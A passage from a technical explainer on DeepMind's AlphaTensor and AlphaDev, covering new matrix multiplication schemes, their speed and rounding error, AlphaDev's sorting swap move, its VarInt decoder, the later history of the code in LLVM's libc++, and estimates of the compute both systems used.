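In standard arithmetic, AlphaTensor only equalled the record of 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it found more than 50,000 schemes that do so. The only one known before was Strassen's algorithm applied twice. At least 14,235 of AlphaTensor's schemes are inequivalent, meaning that no change of basis or reordering turns one into another.

To prove this, Fawzi and colleagues calculated properties that these transformations cannot change. For example, the lists u, v and w of each product each have 16 numbers, so one can write each list as a 4 × 4 matrix and take its rank. In Strassen's scheme applied twice, all three ranks are 4 for one product, 2 for twelve products and 1 for the remaining 36. Comparing ranks separated AlphaTensor's schemes into 38 types, and a finer property distinguished the schemes within each type. None of the 14,235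 is equivalent to Strassen's scheme applied twice.

The variety is mathematically interesting, and it is also useful because someone who wants a fast or accurate method can choose among the schemes. They contain between 455 and 636 non-zero coefficients, so some need many more additions than others, and they also differ in rounding error.

### Multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector

The same game works for related operations. In a skew-symmetric matrix, aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ, so the diagonal is zero and half of the other entries determine the rest. Earlier methods for multiplying such an n × n matrix by a vector used about n² multiplications. AlphaTensor solved the cases n = 3 to 6. Its designers generalised a pattern in the solutions and proved it for every n.

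One way to write the resulting algorithm is to compute wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ) for each pair i < j, and qᵢ = bᵢ(aᵢ₁ + … + aᵢₙ) for each row. Entry i of the answer is then qᵢ plus every w that involves i. This takes n(n − 1)/2 + n multiplications, but all the w's and q's add up to zero, so the last w can be found from the other values without a multiplication. The total is (n − 1)(n + 2)/2, or 54 for n = 10, where the school method needs 90. For large n this is about half the earlier number, and the fraction by which any method could improve on it shrinks to zero as n grows. However, the algorithm uses about n²/2 fewer multiplications but roughly 1.5n² more additions, so it is unlikely to run faster on ordinary numbers.

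### Searching for speed

When AlphaTensor searched for schemes that ran quickly on particular chips, each scheme had to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by splitting each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. The scheme combined the blocks into new 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which the chip's standard routine multiplied.

Whenever a game produced a correct scheme, a server with the target chip compiled and timed it. The player then received an extra reward of

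5 × (time for Strassen applied twice / time for the new scheme − 0.8).

A scheme that ran 5 percent faster than Strassen's therefore scored 0.25 points more than one that matched Strassen's speed, while saving a multiplication added one point. The team added the speed reward only late in training, once AlphaTensor was finding schemes with few multiplications.

Differences of a few percent are hard to measure. With ordinary good practice, the estimated advantage of a single scheme over Strassen's varied from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because the graphics chip's clock frequency kept changing. The team therefore timed Strassen's scheme right after each new one, took the median of four comparisons, and repeated the test on up to 17 servers for the most promising schemes. For the final results on the graphics chip, they fixed the clock frequency and took the median of 200 runs. Repeated estimates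 of the advantage of Strassen's scheme over the standard routine then stayed between 4.15 and 4.3 percent.

That was on an Nvidia V100 graphics chip, where AlphaTensor's scheme gained 8.5 percent over the standard routine, according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI. On Google's TPU v2, an AI chip, Fawzi and colleagues measured these gains over the standard routine:

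| Matrix size | Strassen applied twice | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Replacing 64 block products with 49 would make the calculation 31 percent faster if nothing else took any time, so AlphaTensor's scheme achieved about a third of the possible gain at size 8,192. Strassen's scheme already provides much of that gain. AlphaTensor's ran about 3.5 percent faster on the TPU and 4 percent faster on the V100 than Strassen's applied twice.

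### How much of the gain comes from the compiler?

AlphaTensor's fast schemes beat Strassen's because the compiler, XLA, fuses their additions well. One commenter on the forum LessWrong suspected that the V100 result reflected oddities of XLA in a setting that experts had not seriously optimised.

Earlier work on the same chip supports part of this suspicion. In *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018) wrote code for Strassen's scheme by hand. Applied once, the scheme became faster than Nvidia's library at size 1,536 and ran up to 11 percent faster. Applied twice, it was 19 percent faster at size 20,480. Careful programming of a scheme from 1969 can therefore gain at least as much as searching for new schemes and compiling them automatically. These measurements don't show which scheme is better, because they used different sizes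 and software from AlphaTensor's. Fawzi and colleagues expected that experts could make AlphaTensor's schemes faster by programming them at a lower level.

### Memory and block size

The extra block additions in a fast scheme spend most of their time moving numbers between memory and the processor. Huang, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, blamed this traffic for the poor performance of traditional implementations on all but very large matrices. Storing the intermediate blocks also uses memory. On a V100 GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, Huang and colleagues' code could multiply matrices up to size 36,000, while a conventional version of Strassen's method ran out of memory after 22,500.

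Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, give a formula for when a fast scheme pays off. For Strassen's scheme and two N × N matrices, it simplifies to

N / 26 > P / B,

where P is the number of operations the chip can perform per second and B is the number of matrix entries it can read or write per second. Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and can move 2 trillion of them, so N must exceed about 1,900. On a chip that computed six times as fast with the same memory, the threshold would be about 11,500. Faster processors can therefore make fast schemes less useful unless memory speeds up too.

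Zhu and colleagues built a system that uses AlphaTensor's published schemes. It generates code for each chip, combines the products before they leave the processor, and falls back on the standard method where a formula predicts no gain. They tested it on 960 matrix shapes from three large AI models. On two graphics chips and three conventional processors, it was on average 7.6 to 17.9 percent faster than the best standard library. DeepMind's own code for AlphaTensor's schemes was often slower than the standard routine on the smaller shapes.

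This is better evidence of practical value than the original benchmarks, because it covers several chips and realistic matrix shapes. In one analysis on the H20, choosing among the schemes was about 11 percent faster than always using Strassen's. But Zhu and colleagues say that production deep learning does not use fast schemes, which they attribute to a lack of efficient implementations.

### Rounding errors

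Accuracy is another obstacle. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, and a fast scheme creates large terms that later have to cancel. Suppose that in Strassen's 2 × 2 scheme a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₄ = b₄ = 1,000 and all other entries are 0. The scheme computes m₁ = 1,002,001, m₄ = −1,000, m₅ = 1,000 and m₇ = −1,000,000, so c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 1, which is correct. But a computer that keeps only four significant digits rounds m₁ to 1,002,000 and gets c₁ = 0. The school method still gets 1 because it never mixes the large entries into this result.

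Errors this severe are unusual. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) explain in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* that the practical fast methods are numerically stable, meaning their errors stay within known bounds, but less accurate than the school method. The bounds depend on a scheme's coefficients, so a change of basis can improve accuracy without adding multiplications. Saving additions can reduce accuracy. *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* (2022) found Strassen's original scheme more accurate than Winograd's variant, which uses the same seven multiplications but fewer additions.

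In *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) derived a simple estimate of the typical error for numbers stored in only eight bits. For each product in a scheme, they sum the squares of the numbers in u, in v and in w, and multiply the three sums. They then add the results for all products. The total is 8 for the school method and 32 for Strassen's scheme, where m₁ contributes 8 and the other six products 4 each. The typical error grows with the square root of this total, so Strassen's is twice that of the school method. Xie and colleagues proved that under this estimate every 2 × 2 scheme with seven multiplications has at least 5/3 times the error of the school method. Applying a scheme twice squares its error relative to the school method, giving a factor of 4 for Strassen's and 2.8 for the best alternative.

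AlphaTensor's reward did not account for numerical accuracy, and the schemes it found vary in how accurate they are. Fawzi and colleagues compared its 49-multiplication schemes using two numbers from a standard error bound, where lower is better. Strassen's scheme applied twice has 24 and 144. The new schemes range from 23 to 39 on the first number and from 136 to 1,046 on the second. One scheme has the lowest value on both, making it slightly better than Strassen's, but the worst have a much weaker accuracy guarantee. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) reported that even slightly weaker error bounds led people to avoid fast methods in cases where they were faster.

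### Fast schemes in language models

Matrix multiplication takes up much of a large language model's running time, and it is often done with 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied Strassen's scheme twice in nearly all the linear layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, using an 8-bit floating-point format. The model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 34.6 to 18.8 percent. Adjusting the scheme and the rounding restored accuracy to about its original level.

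But rounding still caused a less visible problem. Each row of these matrices belongs to one position in a text, and a fast scheme adds rows from different positions. In exact arithmetic, the contributions from unrelated rows cancel, but rounding can leave a small error that depends on them. Later text can then affect an earlier result, and one user's request can affect the answer to another in the same batch. In a test of the code from Zhu and colleagues, which applied Strassen's scheme once for 8-bit numbers, changing only the other request altered the model's answers to about 40 percent of 164 factual questions. With standard multiplication, no answer changed.

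Xie and colleagues solved this by converting the entries to 8-bit integers before adding any rows. Sums of integers are exact, so the foreign rows cancel completely. The method gives the same result as standard integer multiplication but uses 49 block products instead of 64. In SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, it processed 1.2 to 5.6 percent more text per second than the program's usual 8-bit method.

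## How does AlphaDev write sorting code, and what did it find?

AlphaDev builds programs one machine instruction at a time. Most of these programs sort only three, four or five numbers. Such routines run very often because a program that sorts a long list usually splits it into smaller and smaller pieces and calls a small sort on many of them. Mankowitz and colleagues worked on fixed sorts, which take an exact number of values (sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5), and variable sorts, which accept any length up to a limit (VarSort3, VarSort4 and VarSort5).

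### Registers and conditional moves

A processor does its work in registers, a few storage places inside the chip that it can reach much faster than main memory. A sorting routine copies the numbers from memory into registers, rearranges them there and writes them back. AlphaDev uses a subset of the instructions for x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. Fixed sorts need only three kinds:

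- mov copies a value from one place to another.
- cmp compares two values and records in a "flag" whether one is less than, equal to or greater than the other.
- cmov, the conditional move, copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting, such as "less".

Conditional moves let a program swap two numbers without a jump. When a jump depends on a comparison, the processor predicts which way the program will go so that it can start later instructions early. If the numbers are in random order, many predictions are wrong, and the processor must discard that work. A conditional move needs no prediction because it always executes, leaving the old value in place if its condition fails.

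Sorting the values in two registers, X and Y, takes four instructions. The program copies X into a spare register T, compares X with Y, copies Y into X if Y is smaller, and copies T into Y under the same condition. It needs the spare copy because the third instruction may overwrite X.

### Sorting networks

The best hand-written routines for sorting a few numbers are sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparators. Each comparator puts the numbers in two given positions in order. For three positions A, B and C, a network can compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. The first two steps move the largest number to C, and the last sorts the other two. The list of comparisons is the same for every input, so the code can be branchless.

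In *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond*, Google engineer Kutenin (2022) counted the instructions that such networks need. Each number has to be loaded from memory and stored again, and each comparator takes four instructions, so a network with n numbers and c comparators takes 2n + 4c instructions. The smallest networks for three, four and five numbers have 3, 5 and 9 comparators, so they take 18, 28 and 46 instructions. AlphaDev had to beat these counts. The networks already have as few comparators as possible, so any saving had to come from the instructions that implement them.

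### The rules of AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues call their game AssemblyGame, after assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions. Its state has two parts:

- the program written so far
- the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs.

Each move appends one legal instruction to the program. The game then runs the program on the test inputs, compares its outputs with the correct answers and computes a reward. One part of the reward depends on correctness, and the other depends on either the program's length, with a penalty for each added instruction, or its measured latency. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and the player wins only if the program is correct and efficient.

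For fixed sorts, the test inputs are enough to prove a program correct. The three kinds of instruction only copy and compare values, so the program's behavior depends on the order of the numbers, not their size. Three numbers can come in 13 orders: six with all three different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. A program that sorts all 13 correctly therefore sorts any three numbers. Four numbers have 75 possible orders, and five have 541.

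AssemblyGame may end with a useless program, whereas every finished game of TensorGame gives a valid scheme. One wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program, which makes it hard to improve a program in small steps. Mankowitz and colleagues compare the number of possible games to the number of possible chess games, which they put at 10¹²⁰.

### A network for programs

AlphaDev plays AssemblyGame with the AlphaZero loop. Its neural network processes the two parts of the state separately. A six-layer transformer takes in the program, representing each instruction by its operation and the places it acts on. A smaller network takes in the values in all registers and memory locations for the test inputs. AlphaDev combines the two outputs into one description of the position and computes the policy and value from it.

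The stored values contain information that is hard to work out from the code alone. For example, after six instructions a register may hold the smaller of B and C for every test input. The transformer would have to infer this from the sequence of copies and comparisons, but the second network receives the values directly.

AlphaDev chooses from few enough possible instructions that its policy can assign a probability to each one. Unlike AlphaTensor, it therefore does not need to sample a small set of candidate moves.

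When the goal is low latency, the value consists of two predictions, one for correctness and one for latency. AlphaDev trains the latency prediction on the measured running times of programs. The tree search uses this prediction because timing every program it considers would take far too long. As a result, AlphaDev had to time fewer than one in 50,000 of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues report that two predictions worked substantially better than a single prediction of the combined reward.

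### Rules that remove moves

The team also reduced the number of moves with six rules:

1. The program reads memory locations in increasing order.
2. It starts using registers in increasing order.
3. It cannot compare two memory locations or make a conditional move into memory.
4. It reads and writes each memory location only once.
5. It cannot use a register that does not yet hold a value.
6. It does not make two comparisons in a row.

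The third and fifth rules exclude illegal instructions. The second rule removes duplicate programs that differ only in the names of their registers. Without it, a sort 3 program, which uses four registers, could appear in 24 equivalent versions. Two comparisons in a row are pointless because the second comparison overwrites the flag from the first.

The other rules could exclude good programs, and some of the published programs break them. One of AlphaDev's 17-instruction programs for sort 3 reads C twice, and reads both B and C before A. A longer one makes two comparisons in a row. Some runs must therefore have used looser rules.

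### Measuring latency

A routine this short runs in a few nanoseconds, so small disturbances can hide the difference between two programs. The team built a separate timing service, with copies on many machines. It measures each program 1,000 times. In each measurement, the program processes 10,000 random inputs while a processor counter records the clock cycles used.

The fifth percentile, which only 5 percent of the measurements fall below, is a better guide than the average, which would include delays from other programs or from data not yet in fast memory. These disturbances almost always add time, so the low end of the range is closer to the program's own speed. During training, the service used 10 machines instead of 100 to reduce computation.

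### The results

AlphaDev found shorter programs than the human benchmarks for every task except sort 4, where it matched them. In separate runs, the team optimised the programs with branches for latency. The last column shows how much less time the resulting programs took than the benchmarks:

| Task | Instructions in human benchmark | Instructions in AlphaDev's shortest program | Time saved by AlphaDev's fastest program |
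|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 67% |

VarInt is a routine for decoding numbers. A modified version of AlphaDev also saved three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8.

### The swap move on (3, 1, 2)

AlphaDev saves an instruction in sort 3 with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the AlphaDev swap move. The table traces the input A = 3, B = 1, C = 2 through one of the 17-instruction programs from their supplement. P, Q, R and S are registers, and each condition refers to the most recent comparison.

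| | Instruction | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy B into S | | | | 1 |
| 2 | copy C into Q | | 2 | | 1 |
| 3 | copy C into R | | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | compare R with S | | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if R ≥ S, copy S into Q | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | if R < S, copy S into R | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | copy R into S | | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | copy A into P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | compare S with P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
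| 10 | if S ≥ P, copy P into S | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | if S < P, copy P into R | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | write R to the third place | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | compare P with Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 14 | if P ≤ Q, copy Q into S | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | if P > Q, copy Q into P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | write S to the second place | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 17 | write P to the first place | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The memory now holds 1, 2, 3. Instructions 1 to 6 are the first comparator, which puts B and C in order. From here on, B means the smaller of the two, which is in Q, and C means the larger, which is in R. Instructions 7 to 11 are the second comparator, which leaves the larger of A and C in R and the smaller in S.

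An ordinary network would now put S and Q in order, with the smaller value, min(A, B, C), in the first place. The program would first have to copy S into P so that it could write the smaller value to P and the larger to S without losing either.

AlphaDev's program skips that copy. The first comparator has ensured that B ≤ C, so min(A, B, C) = min(A, B), which is min(3, 1) = 1 in the example. The register P still holds the original A, so the program can compare it with B. If A ≤ B, then A ≤ B ≤ C, and B is the middle number. Otherwise B is the smallest, and the middle number is min(A, C), which S already holds.

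The swap move only works inside a larger network that has already sorted two of the move's three inputs. Without the first comparator, the shortcut would fail on (3, 2, 1), because min(A, B) is 2 but the smallest number is 1.

According to Kutenin, the best network for four numbers has no suitable place for the swap move, which fits AlphaDev's failure to improve on 28 instructions. The network for five numbers has up to three such places, and using all of them reduces the program from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev's shortest program for five numbers has 42.

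The AlphaDev copy move uses the same idea in sort 8. One part of that network takes four numbers, and one of its outputs is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparators guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so D cannot lower the minimum. The program can therefore compute max(B, min(A, C)), which saves one instruction.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (2023), Mankowitz and Michi compared the two shortcuts to "move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. The swap move also looks like a mistake to anyone who overlooks the first comparator. But it is a much smaller discovery than a new way of sorting, because the network still makes the same comparisons in the same order.

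### Sorting lists of different lengths

The variable sorts gave AlphaDev more freedom because their programs need jumps. The human benchmark contains a complete sorting network for each list length, and it checks the length of the list to choose which network to call. In the VarSort5 benchmark, the networks for two, three, four and five numbers take 8 + 18 + 28 + 46 = 100 instructions by Kutenin's count, and the remaining 15 instructions choose among them.

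AlphaDev's VarSort4 shares code between lists of different lengths. A list of two numbers goes to sort 2. For a longer list, the program immediately sorts the first three numbers. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified version of sort 4, which only has to insert the last number among the three already sorted. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute most of the savings in program length and running time to this simplified version.

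Sharing code makes the program much shorter but only slightly faster. Sorting five numbers never uses the benchmark's separate code for two, three or four, so removing that code does not directly speed up the sort. AlphaDev's shortest version of VarSort5 is 45 percent shorter than the benchmark, while its fastest version takes only about 6 percent less time.

Program length is an unreliable guide to latency for the VarSort tasks. The supplement reports the correlation between length and latency across many correct programs generated for each task, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was at least 0.98 for each of sort 3 to sort 7, but 0.65 for VarSort3, about zero for VarSort4, and −0.68 for VarSort5, where longer programs tended to be faster.

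### Decoding numbers

AlphaDev's largest gain came from a task unrelated to sorting. The task involves VarInt, the encoding for whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and transmitting structured data. Each byte of a VarInt holds seven bits of the number, with the lowest seven in the first byte. The leading bit of each byte is 1 if another byte follows and 0 if not. For example, 300 is 2 × 128 + 44, so its encoding is 10101100 00000010. The first byte contains a leading 1 and 44, and the second contains a leading 0 and 2.

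A decoder normally needs one instruction to test the leading bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found a way to do both with one addition. The first byte of the example, read as an ordinary binary number, is 172. Adding −128 clears the leading bit and gives 44. If that bit had been 0, the result would have been negative. The processor records in its flags whether the result is negative, and later instructions can use this. For the second byte, the program adds −2¹⁴ to the running total in the same way.

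Mankowitz and colleagues report that the resulting program was about three times as fast as the existing open-source one on single values. The existing program has branches and AlphaDev's has none, which probably explains more of the gain than the difference of four instructions. The evidence for correctness is weaker than for the fixed sorts, because the team tested the decoder on 80 inputs that cover common uses, and it could still fail on others.

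The team also tried AlphaDev on a programming contest problem. It found a program with 29 instructions that took 12 percent less time than a human solution with 13. The longer program was faster because it used additions and subtractions instead of slow multiplications. Mankowitz and Michi also report a 30 percent faster routine for hashing inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns data into a short code that a program can use to look up the data quickly. Google released this routine in Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

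### The code in LLVM's library

The fixed sorts went into libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project. Any C++ program that calls libc++'s std::sort function may run them. The team translated AlphaDev's instructions back into C++ so the compiler could produce suitable code for different processors. For sort 5, they chose a 43-instruction program over the shortest one because it led to more efficient C++. LLVM accepted the change, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022), on 8 April 2022, 14 months before the AlphaDev paper appeared.

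DeepMind announced that the new code was up to 70 percent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 percent faster for more than 250,000 elements. The detailed measurements in the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues show where these figures come from. The table gives the time in nanoseconds on Intel's Skylake processor, before and after the change:

| Numbers in the list | 32-bit integers | Change | Floating-point numbers | Change |
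|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 → 2.18 | −55% | 5.28 → 2.07 | −61% |
| 5 | 6.79 → 1.98 | −71% | 7.22 → 2.09 | −71% |
| 16 | 10.5 → 9.5 | −9.1% | 11.0 → 11.3 | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 → 31.9 | −2.8% | 36.0 → 36.2 | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 → 60.8 | −1.0% | 67.6 → 68.4 | +1.2% |

These must be times per number, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds.

The 70 percent reduction in time is relative to the library's old routine, which used branches, not to the 46-instruction sorting network in the table of results. Saving three or four of 46 instructions could not have reduced the time that much, but replacing the old routine with any good branchless network would have brought a large gain.

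For longer lists of integers on Skylake, the change saves between 0.6 and 1.1 nanoseconds per number, almost regardless of length. Longer lists take more rounds of splitting, so the total time per number grows and the saving becomes a smaller share of it. AlphaDev's routines also handle only some of the short pieces. Kutenin explains that libc++ sorts many of them by insertion sort, which puts each number in turn into its place among the earlier ones. It uses this method for pieces of up to 30 elements, depending on the element type.

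The team tested three types of number on three processors. At 262,144 elements, the results range from 2.8 percent faster (64-bit integers on an AMD chip) to 1.2 percent slower (floating-point numbers on Skylake). The announced 1.7 percent speedup was for 32-bit integers on an ARM chip. The paper lists floating-point numbers among the types that improved, but on Skylake, sorting them was slightly slower at almost every length of 16 or more.

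### Did the missing instruction matter?

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains in the library to both the branchless code and the swap move. Their tables compare the new routines only with the old branching ones, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

Kutenin, whom the AlphaDev paper thanks for advice, thinks almost all of the gain came from removing the branches. Kutenin wrote that removing the extra copy between registers is unlikely to make a visible difference in benchmarks for sort 3 or sort 5. The processor can usually carry out such a copy alongside other instructions, without delay.

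Results on ARM chips support this view. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, wrote out sort 3 for a 64-bit ARM processor. ARM has an instruction that selects one of two values and writes it to a third register, so a comparator needs no spare copy for the swap move to remove. Yet after the change to libc++, sort 3 for 32-bit integers took 51 percent less time on ARM, close to the 55 percent reduction on Skylake.

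The plain C++ program with which Neri beat AlphaDev's sort 3 points the same way. It is the ordinary network with three complete comparators, without the swap move. Neri drew 32,768 cases at random from the 13 possible orders and measured how long each program took to sort them. The table shows AlphaDev's time divided by the plain version's, without the test's overhead:

| Processor | clang compiler | gcc compiler |
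|---|---|---|
| Online test server | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Intel i7 10510U | 1.18 | 1.29 |

These ratios do not prove that the swap move is harmful. Neri tested AlphaDev's published assembly code, which the compiler has to keep as written, but it could rearrange the plain version's instructions freely. Compilers can also rearrange the C++ translation in libc++. But if compilers gain more by rearranging instructions than AlphaDev gained by removing one, program length is the wrong thing to optimise at this scale.

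Even branchless small sorts do not always speed up a larger sort. When Justine added C versions of the routines for two to five numbers to a simple sorting function, its speed on an Intel i9-12900KS fell from 275 to 255 megabytes per second. The function already used insertion sort for pieces of up to 32 numbers, and this apparently worked better for the shortest pieces too. This was one program on one computer, but it shows that the benefit depends on the surrounding code.

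### What happened to the code since

Another change to std::sort targeted the step that splits a list. libc++ does this with quicksort, which repeatedly compares numbers with a chosen value and moves them to one side or the other. In *Modify std::sort* (2022), Vaish rewrote this step without branches, using a published technique named BlockQuickSort, and reported up to 50 percent better performance on numbers. The swap move speeds up a different part of the function, but BlockQuickSort had far more potential to speed up sorting long lists because splitting is most of the work.

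Vaish's change went into the library in December 2022, but LLVM's change log shows that the developers removed it from the next release, LLVM 16. Some programs supplied faulty comparison functions, which could make the new code read beyond the end of the list. In March 2023 the developers added optional checks against this. AlphaDev's routines avoid the problem because libc++ uses them only to sort numbers in ordinary ascending or descending order.

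In August 2024 the LLVM developer Nikolas Klauser simplified the sorting code. Before then, only some parts of std::sort called the branchless versions of sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5. Afterwards, every part that called one of these sorts used the branchless version whenever the data allowed it.

In the discussion of *[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024), Di Bella reported that sorting had become about 20 percent slower for collections of 300 elements or fewer. Kornienko put the slowdown at 5 to 25 percent, depending on the platform, but also found that lists of more than 5,000 elements sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast. The speedup did not help Kornienko's team, whose production code sorted shorter lists. The change combined several unrelated modifications, so it is unclear how much of either effect came from the branchless sorts. Dionne, who maintains libc++, suggested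 undoing the change and splitting it up to find the cause.

The developers undid the change on 20 September 2024. Klauser restored it on 30 October, arguing that it also fixed an earlier slowdown for larger inputs and was worth having overall.

AlphaDev's swap move remained in the library after these revisions. In a version of the LLVM source code from 2025 or later, it is a separate function named "partially sorted swap", which sort 3 uses once and sort 5 uses three times. The library still uses the older routines with branches for text and for numbers with a custom comparison function.

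## How much compute did the two systems use?

Both papers describe their hardware in a few lines. Both systems used two generations of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The learner, which updates the network, ran on TPU v3, and the actors, which play the games, ran on the newer TPU v4.

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 64 TPU v3 cores | up to 16 TPU v3 cores |
| Actors | 1,600 on TPU v4 | up to 512 on TPU v4 |
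| Training iterations | 600,000 | 1 million |
| Examples per iteration | 2,048 | 1,024 per core |
| Duration | about a week | at most 2 days |

Neither paper calculates a total from these numbers, and some later papers count only the learner. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) reports that AlphaTensor trained for one week on 64 TPUs. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023), whose own search ran on a single processor thread, mentions only "a 64-core TPU". The actors probably account for about 98 percent of AlphaTensor's chip-hours, so leaving them out understates the total by a factor of about 50.

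### Chip-hours

The totals below are rough estimates from the published hardware counts, not DeepMind's own figures. If each of AlphaTensor's actors used one chip for a week, together they used 1,600 × 168 = 268,800 TPU v4 chip-hours, or about 31 years on one chip. AlphaDev's actors used at most 512 × 48 = 24,576 chip-hours, or nearly three years on one chip.

The learners add little to the total compute. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so AlphaTensor's learner used 32 chips and 5,376 chip-hours, and AlphaDev's learner used at most 384 chip-hours.

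The weakest assumption is that each actor had exactly one chip. Fawzi and colleagues write that the games ran on "standalone TPU v4", which suggests separate chips. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU*, a TPU v4 chip also appears to software as a single core, so one program can use all of it. But the smallest unit that Google rented to customers had four chips, according to *Google Cloud unveils world’s largest publicly available ML hub* (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022). If each actor had four chips, AlphaTensor's total would be about 1.1 million chip-hours. If several actors shared a chip, the total would be below 268,800 chip-hours.

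These experiments were large but not exceptional for Google. Gupta and Sapozhnikov describe a TPU v4 pod as 4,096 connected chips, so AlphaTensor's actors would have taken up about two-fifths of a pod and AlphaDev's would have taken up an eighth. Google used chips in two pods to train its language model PaLM.

### Operations and money

A TPU v4 chip can perform up to 275 trillion operations per second, about 2.2 times as many as a TPU v3. Real programs achieve only part of this peak. An actor's chip may have to wait while the program updates the search tree, so a range of 10 to 50 percent seems reasonable. The number of operations is then

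chip-hours × 3,600 × 275 trillion × utilisation.

Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU v4 records fastest training times on five MLPerf 2.0 benchmarks* gives a 2022 list price of $3.22 per chip-hour.

| Estimate for the actors | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev, at most |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 chip-hours | 268,800 | 24,576 |
| Operations at 10% utilisation | 2.7 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Operations at 50% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² |
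| Cost at the 2022 list price | $866,000 | $79,000 |
| Cost with a 70% discount | $260,000 | $24,000 |

The last row applies the discount that Google Cloud offered for "preemptible" chips, which it can take back at any time. Such chips are fairly well suited to playing games, because when an actor is lost, only its current game is lost. DeepMind and the chips' maker belong to the same company, so DeepMind presumably paid less than an outside customer would.

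The same work has since become cheaper. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists the newer TPU v6e at $1.35 per chip-hour with flexible start times. The v6e has about 3.3 times the peak speed of a TPU v4. If the games ran at the same fraction of peak speed on both chips, AlphaTensor's run would cost about $109,000 and AlphaDev's about $10,000.

### Why playing costs more than training

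Playing uses far more compute than training because the actors run the network many times for each position that the learner sees. Before each real move, AlphaTensor performs up to 800 simulations, and each simulation that reaches a new position runs the network once. A game of 49 moves can therefore require up to 39,200 runs of the network. Fawzi and colleagues let the learner train on each position at most once.

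Training on a position takes about three times as much work as evaluating it, because it also involves calculating how to change the network's parameters. If one evaluation is one unit of work, each position takes about 800 units for playing and 3 for training. Demonstrations and stored games need no new search and make up 30 percent of the training examples for most of the run, which lowers the ratio of playing work to training work to about 190 to 1.

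This simple count is also too low for evaluation during play, because the network generates 32 candidate moves token by token, whereas in training it processes one known move all at once.

The network's published design gives a second estimate of the total. Its main part, the torso, has 24 attention steps. Each step processes 1,250 grid squares, with about 3.1 million multiplications and about as many additions per square, so the torso needs about 190 billion operations per position. Training used 600,000 × 2,048 = 1.2 billion examples, about 850 million of them from new games. With 200 simulations per move in the first 50,000 iterations and 800 afterwards, the torso alone would need about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

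This is near the top of the range in the table and would require the actors' chips to run at about 46 percent of their peak, a rate that is hard to reach, even before counting the work of writing out moves. The true number of evaluations may be lower, because simulations that end the game do not need the network and because the extra examples made by swapping moves may have filled part of the batches. The actors may also have had more than one chip each. This calculation gives no reason to think 268,800 chip-hours is far too high.

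AlphaDev's hardware was split similarly, with about 64 actor chip-hours for every learner chip-hour. Mankowitz and colleagues report that AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs. If that search also used the maximum hardware for the full two days, each program took about seven seconds of chip time. AlphaDev therefore used a lot of computation to choose which programs to try.

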